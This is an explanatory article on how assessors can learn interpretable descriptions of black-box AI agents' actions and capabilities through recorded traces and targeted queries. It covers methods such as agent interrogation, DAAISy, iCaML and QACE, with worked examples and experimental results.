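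An assessor could instead keep the machine-made sets of states and ask people to name them. Konidaris and colleagues did something similar. For each of the robot's symbols, they averaged 200 sample states into one picture and interpreted it as, for example, "the cupboard is open". The average shows a typical case and hides borderline ones, such as a half-open door, so the assessor would still need to run the skill from those states. That requires a list of the skills and a way to start each one separately, which a developer has but an outside assessor often doesn't.

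## How can questions put to an agent reveal what its actions do?

An assessor may know only the names of an agent's actions. Suppose the agent in the locked room has "pick up key", "drop key" and "unlock door" instead of "use". The assessor wants to know when "pick up key" works and what it changes, and describes states with four facts: the key is on the floor under the agent, the agent has the key, the door is locked, and the light is on.

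### What recorded runs show

In one execution trace, the agent picks up the key while the door is locked and the light is on. Afterwards the agent has the key, the floor under it is bare, and the door and light are as before. Nayyar, Verma and Srivastava (2022), in *Differential Assessment of Black-Box AI Agents*, set out what such an observation allows:

| The fact before and after the action | What the action's description may say |
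|---|---|
| True, then true | The action requires the fact to be true, makes it true, or doesn't involve it |
| True, then false | The action makes the fact false, and may require it to be true |
| False, then true | The action makes the fact true, and may require it to be false |
| False, then false | The action requires the fact to be false, makes it false, or doesn't involve it |

The key under the agent and the key in its possession have two possibilities each, and the door and the light have three each, so 2 × 2 × 3 × 3 = 36 descriptions fit the trace. If a second trace shows the same action with the light off, the light can't matter, and 12 descriptions remain.

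If the agent always fetches the key before it unlocks the door, more traces won't show how picking up the key relates to the lock. The agent might be able to pick up the key only while the door is locked, picking up the key might lock the door, or the two might be unrelated.

Stern and Juba (2017), in *Efficient, Safe, and Probably Approximately Complete Learning of Action Models*, express this as bounds on the preconditions and effects of an action *a*. "Facts" here include negative ones, such as "the agent doesn't have the key".

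```
∅ ⊆ pre(a) ⊆ facts that held before a in every trace

facts that a brought about in some trace
    ⊆ eff(a) ⊆ facts that held after a in every trace
```

Stern and Juba's planner uses the most cautious description, in which an action requires every fact that held each time it was taken in the traces. *Learning Safe Numeric Planning Action Models* (2023) describes how to build it by first requiring every fact, then dropping any requirement that was not met when the action succeeded. Plans made this way always work if actions have fixed results and the traces show whole states. But the planner may fail to find a plan when one exists. In Stern and Juba's example, a truck drives from A to B, picks up a package there and delivers it. After this one trace, the description allows the truck to drive from A to B only if the package is at B.

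Stern and Juba prove that m traces are enough if

```
m ≥ (2 · ln d · |A| / ε) · (|X| + log₂(2|A| / δ))
```

where |A| is the number of actions, |X| is the number of variables that describe a state, and d is the largest number of values a variable can take. ε is the share of new problems that the planner may fail to solve, and δ is the chance of doing worse than that. The truck example has twelve actions and two variables, the truck's position (three values) and the package's (four). For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives about 3,600 traces. The guarantee covers only new problems from the same source as the traces, so it is of little use to an assessor who worries about unusual situations.

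A failed attempt can show that an action requires a condition when successes alone cannot. The method in *Action Model Learning with Guarantees* (Aineto and Scala, 2024) keeps track of all the descriptions that fit the evidence, from the most cautious to the most optimistic. Suppose that every time the agent picked up the key, it was in the key's cell and the door was locked. It then tries from the next cell, with the door still locked, and fails. Of the facts that held in every success, only the agent's position has changed, so the action must require the agent to be in the key's cell. If the door had also been unlocked, either difference could explain the failure.

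Some methods learn from action sequences alone, without seeing any states. Gösgens, Jansen and Geffner (2026), in *Learning Lifted Action Models from Traces with Minimal Information*, work out when partial information about actions and states is enough. But recordings contain only the situations the agent happened to meet. Verma, in *Data Efficient Paradigms for Personalized Assessment of Taskable AI Systems*, warns that methods that only observe are "susceptible to learning buggy models".

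### Finding a query that separates two descriptions

In *Asking the Right Questions*, Verma, Marpally and Srivastava (2019) let the assessor choose the situations in which the agent acts. Their agent interrogation algorithm, presented in 2021, needs the agent's list of actions, a test for each of the user's predicates, and a simulator in which the agent can act. The agent doesn't need to know the user's vocabulary. Each query consists of a starting state and a sequence of actions. The agent carries out as many of the actions as it can, then reports how many it completed and the state it reached.

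Each fact in an action's precondition may be positive (it must be true), negative (it must be false) or absent. The effect has the same three options, which makes nine combinations per fact. One action therefore has up to 9ⁿ possible descriptions for n facts, or 6,561 for the four facts here. Verma and colleagues exclude two redundant combinations per fact, such as requiring a fact to be true and then making it true, which leaves 7⁴ = 2,401. Two actions and five facts still give 7¹⁰, or about 282 million, possible models.

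The algorithm starts with an empty description and fills in one place at a time, such as "door locked" in the precondition of "pick up key", rather than listing complete descriptions. For each place, it writes three versions, with the fact positive, negative and absent, and looks for a query that distinguishes each pair. When it discards a version, it also rules out every complete description that contains it. Discarding one version of the first place rules out 2,187 of the 6,561 complete descriptions, or a third.

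To find a query for which the two versions predict different answers, the algorithm gives a planner a problem with two copies of every fact, one for each version's predictions. The planner may use an action if at least one version allows it. If both do, each copy changes as its version predicts. The planner reaches its goal when only one version allows the next action, or when some fact is true in one copy and false in the other.

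Verma and colleagues collected up to 60 possible starting states by having the agent act at random in the simulator. If the planner finds no suitable sequence from one state, the algorithm tries the next.

### One query from start to finish

Suppose the algorithm already knows what "drop key" does and that "pick up key" requires the key to be under the agent. It now compares two versions of "pick up key":

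| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Requires | Key under the agent, door locked | Key under the agent |
| Makes true | Agent has the key | Agent has the key |
| Makes false | Key under the agent | Key under the agent |

The algorithm takes a starting state in which the agent is holding the key beside the unlocked door. The planner finds the sequence "drop key, pick up key". Both versions predict that the key will be under the agent after the first action. Version 1 then predicts that the agent will fail to pick up the key because the door is unlocked, while Version 2 predicts that the agent will succeed.

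The agent completes both actions and ends up with the key, so the algorithm discards Version 1. Ordinary traces are unlikely to include this test, because an agent leaving the room has no reason to drop the key and pick it up again.

In a third version, the agent can pick up the key only if the door is unlocked. To test this, the algorithm puts the agent over the key with the door locked and asks it to pick up the key. The agent succeeds, which rules out the third version. The door stayed unlocked in the first query and locked in the second, so picking up the key neither locks nor unlocks it.

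If the agent can't finish a sequence, the algorithm keeps both versions. For example, it might test whether the lock matters before it has established that the key must be under the agent. If it starts the agent in the wrong cell, the agent will fail whether or not the lock matters. To work out the failed action's preconditions, the algorithm looks for a state in which that action works and compares it with the state in which the action failed.

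### What the algorithm guarantees

Verma and colleagues prove that the planning problem has a solution exactly when some sequence of actions from the given starting state separates the two versions. They also prove that the algorithm always finishes and never discards a model that is consistent with the agent. Every model it returns gives the same answers as the agent.

The algorithm may return more than one model. For instance, two models may differ only in whether "pick up key" requires that the agent doesn't already have the key. With only one key in the room, the agent can't have the key while standing over it, so no query can tell these models apart.

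The proofs assume that actions always have the same results, that the simulator and the predicate tests are accurate, and that some description in the user's vocabulary fits the agent exactly. The last assumption fails for the keystroke E in the Zelda-like game if the vocabulary has no word for the direction Link faces. The set of starting states also matters, because a query may be possible only from a state outside that set.

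### How many queries it takes

The main experiments used ten domains from planning competitions. Each agent followed a PDDL file that the algorithm couldn't see. These are the results for six of the domains:

| Domain | Predicate instances | Actions | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gripper | 5 | 3 | 17 |
| Blocksworld | 9 | 4 | 48 |
| Logistics | 18 | 6 | 68 |
| Termes | 22 | 7 | 134 |
| Rovers | 82 | 9 | 370 |
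| Freecell | 100 | 10 | 535 |

No query needed more than three actions. The average time per query was under 25 milliseconds in every domain except Freecell, where it was 2.24 seconds.

For comparison, Verma and colleagues gave random traces to FAMA, a program that learns from recordings. FAMA sometimes came close to the correct model sooner, but its accuracy kept rising and falling as it received more traces, so an assessor wouldn't know when to stop.

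The algorithm also found the correct models for two simulators that report states as images, after 201 queries for the puzzle game Sokoban and 252 for a game called Doors. The researchers wrote a classifier for each predicate to turn the images into facts. In all these tests, the researchers had chosen environments built from a PDDL model, so a correct model existed. The results don't show how well the method works on an agent that no PDDL model fits exactly.

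### When observations contain errors

Discarding a description after one contradiction can eliminate the true description if a camera or classifier was wrong. Jewett, Solow and Saisubramanian (2026) address this problem in *Learning Action Models with Conditional and Quantified Effects via Uncertainty-Guided Exploration*. Their program, OHCAM, instead multiplies a description's probability by a factor ε, between 0 and 1, for each wrong prediction. If ε is 0.1, a description with one wrong prediction is 1,000 times as probable as an equally simple one with four.

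OHCAM chooses actions for which the probable descriptions' predictions differ most, as measured by entropy. When two descriptions predict different results, the entropy is 1 bit if they are equally probable, but only 0.47 bits if their probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, because one result is then much more likely.

OHCAM can also learn effects that depend on circumstances, which the interrogation algorithm can't express. For example, wiping a plate with a dirty sponge makes the plate dirtier, and wiping a plate with a can on it knocks the can off. Jewett and colleagues tested OHCAM in six simulated domains, letting it learn from 100 actions in each. A planner using the learned models solved at least 96% of new tasks in five domains and 70% in the sixth. On a real robot arm with an error rate of about 5%, OHCAM learned from 250 actions in each of two domains, and the planner then solved all 15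 test tasks. However, OHCAM returns the most probable description, which may be wrong.

### Asking only about what has changed

An update to the agent can make its description wrong, and repeating the whole interrogation after each update would be wasteful. Nayyar and colleagues' method, DAAISy, instead starts from the old description and a few new traces. In their example, a planetary rover could collect rock samples with its battery half charged before an update but needs a full battery afterwards.

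New abilities are the easier kind of change to find. If the old description lists a full battery as a requirement for collecting a rock, but a new trace shows the rover collecting one at half charge, DAAISy marks that requirement as doubtful.

A lost ability causes no such conflict, because the traces contain only actions that succeeded. DAAISy therefore looks for detours. It works out the shortest plan between two recorded states under the old description and compares it with what the agent did. Suppose the old plan starts with "collect rock", but the updated rover first drives to a charger. The plans differ at the first step, so DAAISy marks everything in the description of "collect rock" as doubtful. This comparison requires an agent that always follows a shortest plan, because otherwise the agent may take a detour without having lost an ability.

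DAAISy then asks queries about the doubtful parts only. Nayyar and colleagues tested it on six competition domains, with one trace of ten actions for each. The original PDDL file served as the updated agent, and they made the "old" descriptions by changing entries at random. With half of the entries changed, these are the average numbers of queries that DAAISy and the full interrogation needed to reach the same accuracy:

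| Domain | Entries in the description | DAAISy | Starting afresh | Queries saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rovers | 402 | 61 | 316 | 81% |
| Termes | 134 | 27 | 115 | 77% |
| Blocksworld | 52 | 11.4 | 40 | 72% |
| Satellite | 50 | 9 | 34 | 74% |
| Miconic | 36 | 7.7 | 32 | 76% |
| Gripper | 20 | 6.5 | 15 | 57% |

However, the full interrogation eventually reaches a completely correct description, while DAAISy may not. When more than half of the entries had changed, DAAISy's descriptions were at least 70% accurate in five of the six domains. Real updates may be less random than these changes, which could make them easier or harder to find.

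DAAISy misses any change that the new traces don't reveal. For example, an update might alter an action that the recorded task didn't need, or remove one route when another of the same length exists. DAAISy also assumes that the old predicates are still adequate. Its final description is guaranteed to agree with the traces and the agent's answers, but some of the entries it never checked may be out of date. Because DAAISy needs fewer queries than learning from scratch, an assessor could use some of the difference to check a random sample of those entries.

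*Epistemic Exploration for Generalizable Planning and Learning in Non-Stationary Settings* (Karia, Verma and colleagues, 2024) uses similar targeted exploration in environments where the rules keep changing and outcomes vary by chance.

### What a shared list of actions leaves out

The interrogation algorithm and DAAISy both require the assessor and the agent to share a list of actions. Verma argues that developers could reasonably provide a simulator for such tests, because they wouldn't have to reveal the agent's software. But the assessor specifies every action in a query, so the answers don't depend on the agent's own planning.

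In the corridor from the Zelda-like game, the agent that looks five keystrokes ahead and the one that looks nine ahead would give identical answers, because both would enter whatever keystrokes the assessor specified. But only the second can get the key from the start when that is its only goal. "Get the key" isn't on either agent's list of actions, so an assessor would have to discover it as a capability before asking when the agent can do it.

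## How can capabilities be discovered when nobody has listed them?

An assessor who has only a list of an agent's keystrokes can still record what the agent does with them. In Verma and colleagues' work on the Zelda-like game, an algorithm called iCaML (interactive Capability Model Learning) translates such recordings into the user's words. It treats every change in the translation as a result that the agent may be able to bring about again. It then tests these candidates by giving the agent states to reach, without telling it which keys to press.

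### What the assessor has to supply

The algorithm needs the agent, a simulator, and a vocabulary with a test for each predicate. The agent must accept tasks of the form "get from this state to that one", attempt them in the simulator and report whether it succeeded. The assessor doesn't need to see the keystrokes, because the recordings contain only states.

The vocabulary for the Zelda-like game has seven predicates. Four were introduced earlier, and the other three record whether a cell contains a wall, whether a cell is clear and whether Link has escaped.

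Srivastava and Verma list one more input, which the original paper leaves implicit. It is a sampler, a program that does the reverse of the predicate tests by taking a description and producing a full game state that fits it. A sampler is easy to write for a small grid, where it can, for example, put Link and Ganon in neighbouring cells and pick a direction for Link to face. Writing one for an agent that works on an office computer would be much harder, because a full state includes every file, open window and login.

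### From a recording to candidate capabilities

The assessor gives the agent random tasks, each with a starting state and a goal state, and records every state on the way. In a talk about the algorithm, Verma and colleagues use a recording of the keystrokes S, A, E, A. Suppose Link starts in cell 6,3 facing up, with Ganon on his left in cell 5,3:

| Keystroke | What happens on the screen | Description in the user's vocabulary |
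|---|---|---|
| (start) | Link faces up | Link at 6,3; Ganon alive at 5,3, next to Link |
| S | Link turns down | The same |
| A | Link turns left, towards Ganon | The same |
| E | Ganon disappears | Link at 6,3; cell 5,3 clear |
| A | Link moves one cell left | Link at 5,3; cell 6,3 clear |

The predicate tests turn each of the five screens into a list of true statements. The vocabulary has no word for the direction Link faces, so the first three lists are identical. The algorithm deletes the repeats, which leaves three descriptions, and treats each of the two changes between them as a candidate capability.

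The algorithm finds a candidate's effects by comparing the lists before and after the change. In the first change, the statement "5,3 is clear" appears, and three statements disappear: that Ganon is alive, that he is at 5,3, and that Link is next to him. The recording also limits the possible preconditions. Link didn't have the key at the time, so having it can't be a requirement, although *not* having it still could be.

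So far the candidate is about one monster in one cell. The algorithm generalises it by sorting the statements into a fixed order and numbering the objects as they come up:

```
(alive ganon)  (at link 6,3)  (at ganon 5,3)  (next_to ganon)
(alive ?1)     (at ?2 ?3)     (at ?1 ?4)      (next_to ?1)
```

Ganon gets the same number each time, so the pattern still shows that the living monster, the monster in the second cell and the monster beside Link are the same monster. If Link defeats Ganon elsewhere on the grid, the numbering produces the same pattern, and the algorithm merges the two candidates.

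The merged description is still incomplete, because a recording reveals an effect only if that effect wasn't already true. For example, if Link already had the key every time he defeated Ganon, the recordings couldn't show whether defeating Ganon gives him a key.

### Giving the agent states to reach

As in the earlier interrogation algorithm, each candidate capability requires two decisions per predicate, one for the precondition and one for the effect. Seven predicates and six capabilities give at least 84 decisions, though some can be settled from the recordings. To compare two versions of a description, iCaML uses the same planning method to find a query whose answer differs between them.

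The steps in such a query are now capabilities, and the agent has no key labelled "defeat Ganon". The assessor can't translate the capability into keystrokes either, because the right keystrokes depend on where Link is and which way he faces. The algorithm therefore converts the query into a series of states, called waypoints, and asks whether the agent can get from each one to the next:

```
query       start in s̃₀, then use capabilities c₁, c₂, …, cₙ
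waypoints   s̃₀, s̃₁, …, s̃ₙ     where s̃ᵢ is what cᵢ should produce from s̃ᵢ₋₁
questions   can the agent get from s₀ to s₁?  from s₁ to s₂?  …
```

The states with a tilde are descriptions, which the sampler turns into full game states, written without a tilde. The agent receives only the full states. It tries to reach each waypoint using its own planning or policy, and the algorithm stops at the first failure.

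In the talk's example, the assessor wants to know what happens if the agent goes to the door and opens it without the key. The algorithm first checks whether the agent can get from the starting state to a state in which Link is next to the door. It then checks whether the agent can get from there to a state in which the door is open and Link still lacks the key. The agent can reach the first state but not the second, and the algorithm translates these results into "the agent reaches the door but doesn't open it".

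The recording of Ganon's defeat did not show whether Link must be without the key to defeat him. To test this, the algorithm sets up a level in which Link has the key and stands next to a living Ganon. The next waypoint is the same state without Ganon. If Link had to be without the key, the agent could not reach that waypoint. The agent reaches it, so the algorithm discards the version of the precondition with that requirement, and the precondition no longer mentions the key.

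A success is firm evidence of the capability, because the agent reached the second waypoint. A failure is harder to interpret, because the sampler also has to choose a direction for Link to face in that waypoint. A policy that defeats Ganon and then stops could fail the task only because Link is facing the wrong way.

After all its queries, the algorithm arrives at this description, here with more readable variable names:

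```
(:capability c4
  :parameters (?player ?here ?monster ?there)
  :precondition (and (at ?player ?here) (at ?monster ?there)
                     (next_to ?monster) (alive ?monster))
  :effect (and (not (alive ?monster)) (not (at ?monster ?there))
               (not (next_to ?monster)) (clear ?there)))
```

The algorithm numbers its capabilities instead of naming them, so "c4" appears where a person would write "defeat Ganon". The description omits the keystrokes and everything that turned out not to matter, such as the key, the door and the walls elsewhere on the grid.

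### How the vocabulary sets the size of a capability

The second change in the recording was Link's step from 6,3 to 5,3. It became a candidate in the same way as Ganon's defeat, although a user would hardly call it a capability. The vocabulary records which cell Link is in, so every step changes the description.

The corridor from earlier shows how much depends on this. Link starts in cell 1, with Ganon in cell 4, the key in cell 6 and the door in cell 8. Suppose the level ends when the door opens. The last column of the table follows only some of the facts, namely what Link is next to, whether Ganon is alive, whether Link has the key and whether he has escaped:

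| Keystroke | Link's cell afterwards | Change in the selected facts |
|---|---|---|
| D | 2 | None |
| D | 3 | Link is next to Ganon |
| E | 3 | Ganon is dead and Link is no longer next to him |
| D | 4 | None |
| D | 5 | Link is next to the key |
| E | 5 | Link has the key and is no longer next to it |
| D | 6 | None |
| D | 7 | Link is next to the door |
| E | 7 | Link has escaped |

When the vocabulary includes Link's cell, each of the nine keystrokes produces a candidate, and six of these are single steps. When it includes only the selected facts, there are six candidates: go next to Ganon, defeat him, go next to the key, pick it up, go next to the door and open it. Verma and colleagues report the same six capabilities for their game. If the assessor tracked only whether Link has escaped, the nine keystrokes would form a single capability.

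Verma and colleagues handle this by letting the user name properties of interest, reasoning that a complete list of capabilities may be irrelevant to what the user needs. If the user names every fact in the vocabulary, each step counts again. The paper doesn't explain how the program uses these properties to divide up a recording. Presumably it uses a method like the one in the last column of the table, because the reported capabilities include whole walks even though the vocabulary records Link's cell.

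The choice of properties limits what the algorithm can find. A user who names only the key and the door won't get "defeat Ganon" as a capability, even if the agent defeats him in every recording. An assessor doesn't have to list an agent's capabilities in advance, but does have to list the facts that those capabilities might change, which is a serious restriction when looking for capabilities that nobody has thought of.

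### What the theorems guarantee

Verma and colleagues prove four results about the descriptions. They assume a deterministic environment with fixed rules, in which the agent sees the whole state. They also make two more demanding assumptions, expressibility and local connectivity.

The first theorem, on consistency, guarantees that for every change in the recordings, the finished list contains a capability that produces it. The raw candidates meet this condition trivially, but the algorithm keeps adding preconditions and effects, and the theorem ensures that none of these additions conflicts with a recording.

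The descriptions are also maximally consistent, meaning that any further condition or effect would contradict some possible run of some agent that could have produced the same recordings. For example, the precondition for defeating Ganon can't include "Link has the key", because such an agent could defeat him without it. By the same standard, the precondition should include "Ganon is alive", because a defeated Ganon vanishes from the grid and so no run could contradict that condition. It should also include "Ganon's cell isn't clear", which the published description leaves out, though this makes no practical difference.

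This standard includes a condition only when evidence supports it, so where evidence is thin, its descriptions are more generous than the cautious ones that Stern and Juba's planner uses. An assessor worried about an agent's hidden abilities may prefer the generous description, while a user about to rely on the agent may prefer the cautious one.

The third theorem, that every capability in the finished list is realizable, matters most to such a user. "Realizable" means only that a suitable sequence of primitive actions exists in the game, whether or not the agent would find it.

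Suppose the agent that tries at most five keystrokes is in a long, empty corridor. If every recording and query starts the agent within five cells of the door, the algorithm may list going next to the door as something the agent can do from anywhere. From 20 cells away, the agent would fail. The capability is still realizable, because pressing D enough times would get the agent there.

The theorem excludes this case by assuming expressibility, meaning that some description in the user's vocabulary fits the agent exactly and gives each capability one definite result. The vocabulary has no predicate for distance, so no description fits an agent that can reach the door only from nearby. But whether a vocabulary fits depends on how the agent works, which the assessor can't see. Contradictory test results would prove the assumption false, but no amount of external testing can confirm it.

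A vocabulary may also be unable to express what a capable agent can do. The Zelda vocabulary, for example, has no predicate for whether two cells are connected. The statement "Link can go from his cell to any clear cell" is false if walls surround one of the clear cells, and this vocabulary cannot express that exception in general.

By the last theorem, the probability of finding every capability that the vocabulary can express approaches 1 as the number of random recordings grows without limit. This holds only if each capability has some chance of appearing in a recording. If the agent opens a door in one recording in a hundred, there is still about a 5% chance that 300 recordings will include no example of it. If the assessor's random tasks never give the agent a reason to open a door, more recordings may not help.

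### Why a missing direction is harmless and a missing battery isn't

In the Zelda-like game, four different screens fit the description "Link at 6,3, Ganon at 5,3". The algorithm may have tested the agent from only one of them, yet its description covers all four. The assumption of local connectivity justifies this step. It requires that some sequence of primitive actions leads from any detailed state to any other with the same description.

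The direction the player faces meets this requirement. If the agent succeeded when Link faced left and he now faces up, pressing A turns him left without moving him, and the agent can continue as before. None of the vocabularies for the four games in the experiments records this direction, but an agent can correct it with a keystroke.

A delivery robot's vocabulary might cover rooms and boxes but not its battery. When the robot is in the laboratory, it then has the same description whether its battery is full or empty. It can drain a full battery by running its motors on the spot, but it can't recharge itself afterwards because it can't move. Local connectivity therefore fails, and the proof no longer covers a description such as "if the robot is in the laboratory, it can take a box to the warehouse".

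The output would not reveal this problem to the assessor. If the simulator always starts the robot with a full battery, every answer fits the description and the algorithm finishes normally. An assessor could look for such problems by repeating a question with different detailed states that share the same description. If the robot succeeds from one state and fails from another, the vocabulary is missing a detail that affects the outcome.

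Local connectivity is a property of the environment, so an assessor with a simulator can check parts of it directly. Removing predicates from the vocabulary shortens descriptions but makes this assumption harder to satisfy. For example, if a vocabulary leaves out both Link's cell and his direction, two states in which he is on opposite sides of an impassable wall get the same description, even though no keystrokes can take him from one to the other.

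The proof is also weak here because Verma and colleagues infer that the agent can follow a suitable sequence of actions, when local connectivity means only that one exists. An A* agent with enough time would find the keystroke that turns Link left. But a fixed policy might have no response when Link faces up beside Ganon, in which case the description would be wrong for that policy even though the game satisfies local connectivity.

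### Tests on four small games

Verma and colleagues tested the algorithm on the Zelda-like game and three other grid games. In Cook-Me-Pasta, the player combines raw pasta with boiling water, combines tuna with sauce, and then mixes the two results. The player may first need a key to reach the ingredients. In Escape, the player pushes blocks into holes to clear a path to a piece of cheese. In Snowman, the player must stack three pieces in the right order on one cell but can carry only one piece at a time.

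For each game and grid size, they generated a random level whose goal was one of the user's properties of interest, and used the agent's solution as the recording. Walls or other obstacles filled 20% of the cells, except in Escape. Search agents answered the questions with A*, while policy agents followed hand-written rules.

The number of queries rose with grid size in all four games, for both kinds of agent. Policy agents needed more queries in almost every case because many waypoints lay off their routes. But they answered each query faster because they only had to follow their rules, while search agents had to explore the state space again for each one.

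These experiments measured effort, and the paper's claim that the descriptions are correct rests on its theorems. The researchers didn't separately test the descriptions against what each agent could do, for instance by running the agents on new levels and counting wrong predictions. Such a test would have shown how often the assumptions fail in practice. It would have been especially useful for the policy agents, because a hand-written policy can easily fail from some of the states that a description covers.

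The paper allows for learned policies but doesn't test any. Expressibility is a much bolder assumption for a neural network than for a hand-written policy, whose rules somebody could state in a few lines, often in much the same terms as the user's vocabulary. A neural network may succeed from one state and fail from another for reasons that no predicate in the vocabulary captures.

The agents also attempted every task and reported the outcome truthfully. If an agent doesn't try, the algorithm treats this as an ordinary failure and may add a precondition that the agent doesn't need. The agents accepted any full game state as a goal. A language-model agent usually takes its goals in words, so an assessor would have to write each waypoint as an instruction and then judge whether the agent had followed it.

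The researchers' group at Arizona State University, AAIR-lab, has published its code as *Interactive Capability Model Learning (iCaML)*. Anyone who wants to repeat the experiments can start there, though the group warns that it is research code and mostly undocumented.

### Whether people understand the descriptions

For the user study that compared keystrokes with capabilities, the researchers recruited 108 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and randomly assigned 54 to each group. Participants answered five questions about how Link could get from one pictured state to another, plus a sixth that contained its own answer. The researchers discarded the responses of everyone who got the sixth question wrong. They report discarding 23 responses, which would leave 85, but their results cover 84 people, 41 in the keystroke group and 43 in the capability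 group. The one-person discrepancy doesn't affect the conclusion.

The capability group was faster by a statistically significant margin (p < 0.05) on all five questions, but the paper reports no significance test for the group's higher accuracy. In one sample question, the keystroke group had to compare strings of more than a dozen letters, three of which began with the same ten keystrokes, while the capability group chose among short lists of phrases such as "defeat Ganon".

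Before these questions, each person in the capability group chose a phrase from a list of eight to sum up each description. All 43 chose correctly for four of the six capabilities. For "go next to door", 9% chose "go next to wall" instead, and for "pick key", 16% chose "break key". The later questions used each person's chosen phrase, so any misreading carried over.

The results suggest that people can read this kind of description without training and combine several capabilities into a plan, at least in a simple game whose rules they have just learned. They don't show whether a description helps users notice what an agent can't do, which usually matters more for safety. The study also didn't test whether the descriptions matched the agent's behaviour, and someone who correctly reads a wrong description will make wrong predictions.

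Verma and colleagues present the restriction to fixed outcomes as a starting point, and later work relaxes it. *Learning AI-System Capabilities under Stochasticity*, by Verma, Karia and colleagues, describes a version for environments with chance outcomes. It used 528 queries for the Zelda-like game, 592 for Escape, 849 for *Montezuma* and 34 for a simulated driver. The driver was the only case in which they could check the version's accuracy against a known correct model. In *Discovering and Learning Probabilistic Models of Black-Box AI Capabilities*, Bramblett, Karia and colleagues (2025) choose test tasks with Monte Carlo tree search, which explores possible sequences by sampling them at random. Their descriptions list each capability's possible outcomes and their probabilities.

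## How are chance, side effects and failure written into a description?

The description of "defeat Ganon" from the Zelda-like game gives one definite result. If Link wins only seven fights out of ten, three fights contradict "Link can defeat Ganon" and the other seven contradict "Link can't defeat Ganon", so a method that discards a description after one contradiction discards both. A description that allows for chance has to list the possible results and how often each occurs, including side effects such as a flat battery or an opened door.

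### Learning from where the agent starts and ends

One early approach needs very little information about the agent. In *Learning of Agent Capability Models with Applications in Multi-agent Planning*, Zhang and Kambhampati (2014) wanted robots to predict their human co-workers' abilities without having a list of each person's actions or watching every step. *Capability Models and Their Applications in Planning* (Zhang, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, 2015) develops the idea further, defining a capability as a pair of partial states and the probability that the agent has some way of getting from the first to the second.

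Their main example is a worker who delivers packages. The relevant facts include whether the worker is strong, has money, has a trolley and has delivered the package. A Bayesian network, a graph whose arrows show which facts affect the probability of which others, contains each fact twice, once for the start and once for the end. For each combination of facts that point to a given fact, the network keeps two numbers, a and b. It adds 1 to a whenever the fact turns out true and 1 to b whenever it turns out false, and estimates

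```
P(fact is true) = a / (a + b)
```

Suppose a and b both start at 1. If the worker delivers nine of ten packages with a trolley and four of ten without one, the estimates are 10/12, or 83%, and 5/12, or 42%. The manager could then send a robot to bring the worker a trolley. The manager needs to know only how each trip began and ended.

However, such records don't show what the worker was trying to do. A strong worker who rarely receives a delivery task would seem unable to deliver. The figures might also overstate how much the trolley helps, for instance if the worker takes it only on easy routes. An assessor who can assign tasks and choose the starting conditions avoids both problems.

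A capability in this approach can also have requirements and side effects that its description leaves out. Zhang and colleagues give the example "has coffee beans, therefore can have coffee". Making the coffee may also require water and may leave the kitchen dirty, but the description mentions neither. The network can estimate the probability of a dirty kitchen only if somebody included the kitchen among its facts and connected it to the others.

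Old evidence can also make the estimate slow to change. After 80 deliveries in 100 trips, the estimate is 79%. If the worker then injures an arm and fails ten times in a row, the estimate falls only to 72%. Zhang and colleagues suggest occasionally dividing a and b by a constant. If the manager had divided both by ten before the injury, the same ten failures would have lowered the estimate to 40%.

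They tried their method on 20 small block-stacking problems, after removing between one and five actions from the solutions. The method learned enough to suggest intermediate states on the way to a goal, but they describe the evaluation as preliminary and didn't measure how accurate the probabilities were.

### One capability with several results

Verma, Karia and Srivastava (2023), in *Autonomous Capability Assessment of Sequential Decision-Making Systems in Stochastic Settings*, let the assessor give the agent instructions. Their algorithm, QACE, needs the names of the agent's capabilities, a test for each predicate, and usually a simulator. In their example, a café robot has a capability called "pick-item". It requires that the robot's arm be empty, that the robot have charge, and that the robot and the item be in the same place. When these conditions hold, one of three things happens:

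| Probability | What changes |
|---|---|
| 0.7 | The robot holds the item, which is no longer where it was |
| 0.2 | The robot loses all its charge |
| 0.1 | Nothing |

QACE learns such a description in two phases. The first ignores the probabilities and determines which conditions are necessary and which results are possible. Like the earlier interrogation algorithm, QACE does this by looking for queries that distinguish between two versions of a description.

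QACE gives the agent a policy rather than a fixed list of instructions, because the right second step may depend on how the first one turned out. For example, a policy might tell the robot to pick up an item if there is one on the table and its arm is empty, to go to the dishwasher if it is holding an item elsewhere, and to put the item in if it is holding one there. The planner chooses a policy that makes the two versions' predictions differ at some point, whichever of the known results occurs. The agent runs the policy several times, five in the experiments, and QACE counts a result as possible if it occurs even once.

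In the second phase, QACE estimates each probability by dividing the number of times a result occurred by the number of times the agent used the capability.

### How much a success rate of 70% is worth

Suppose the robot picks up the item in 70 of 100 runs. The standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 100), or about 0.046, so the 95% interval runs from about 61% to 79%.

The uncertainty grows when a job requires several successes. If the attempts are independent and nothing else goes wrong, the robot has a 0.7³, or 34%, chance of finishing a job that requires picking up three items. Using the two ends of the interval instead of 0.7 gives 23% and 49%.

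Attempts often aren't independent. In the table, two-thirds of the robot's failures drain the battery, and the robot can't pick anything up without charge. It can try again only after the 10% of runs in which nothing changes, so its chance of success within three attempts is 0.7 + 0.07 + 0.007, or about 78%. If it could always try again, the chance would be 97%. An assessor who had recorded only "70% success" couldn't calculate the 78% figure.

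Rare results are easy to miss altogether. The café robot's vocabulary has five predicates. QACE checks each as a possible precondition and as a possible effect, which takes at least 2 × 5 × 5 = 50 runs per capability. A result with a 2% probability on each run has a 36% chance of never occurring in those 50.

Verma and colleagues prove that the first phase finds all the right conditions and results if the user's vocabulary contains exactly the predicates needed to describe the agent's behaviour. The results must also be identifiable for the probabilities to converge to the true values as the number of runs grows, meaning that from at least one state, each result leaves a different trace. Suppose opening a cupboard sometimes also switches on a light. If the light is already on, the two results look the same, so the assessor has to count runs that start with the light off.

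### Testing QACE against known agents

The researchers tested QACE on five agents:

| Agent | Predicates | Capabilities | An example of chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Café robot | 5 | 4 | Picking up an item can fail |
| Warehouse robot | 8 | 4 | Handling an object can destroy it |
| Driver | 4 | 2 | A journey can cause a flat tyre |
| Emergency responder | 13 | 10 | Recovery depends partly on where treatment takes place |
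| Lift controller | 12 | 10 | Moving between lifts has uncertain results |

Accuracy was measured by the variational distance, the average difference between the true and predicted probabilities over a set of test transitions. If the true probabilities for "pick-item" are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and the learned ones are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the distance over these three results is (0.1 + 0.1 + 0) / 3, or about 0.07. QACE's distance was close to zero for all five agents, although it had learned from one small problem with at most seven objects and was tested on problems with more.

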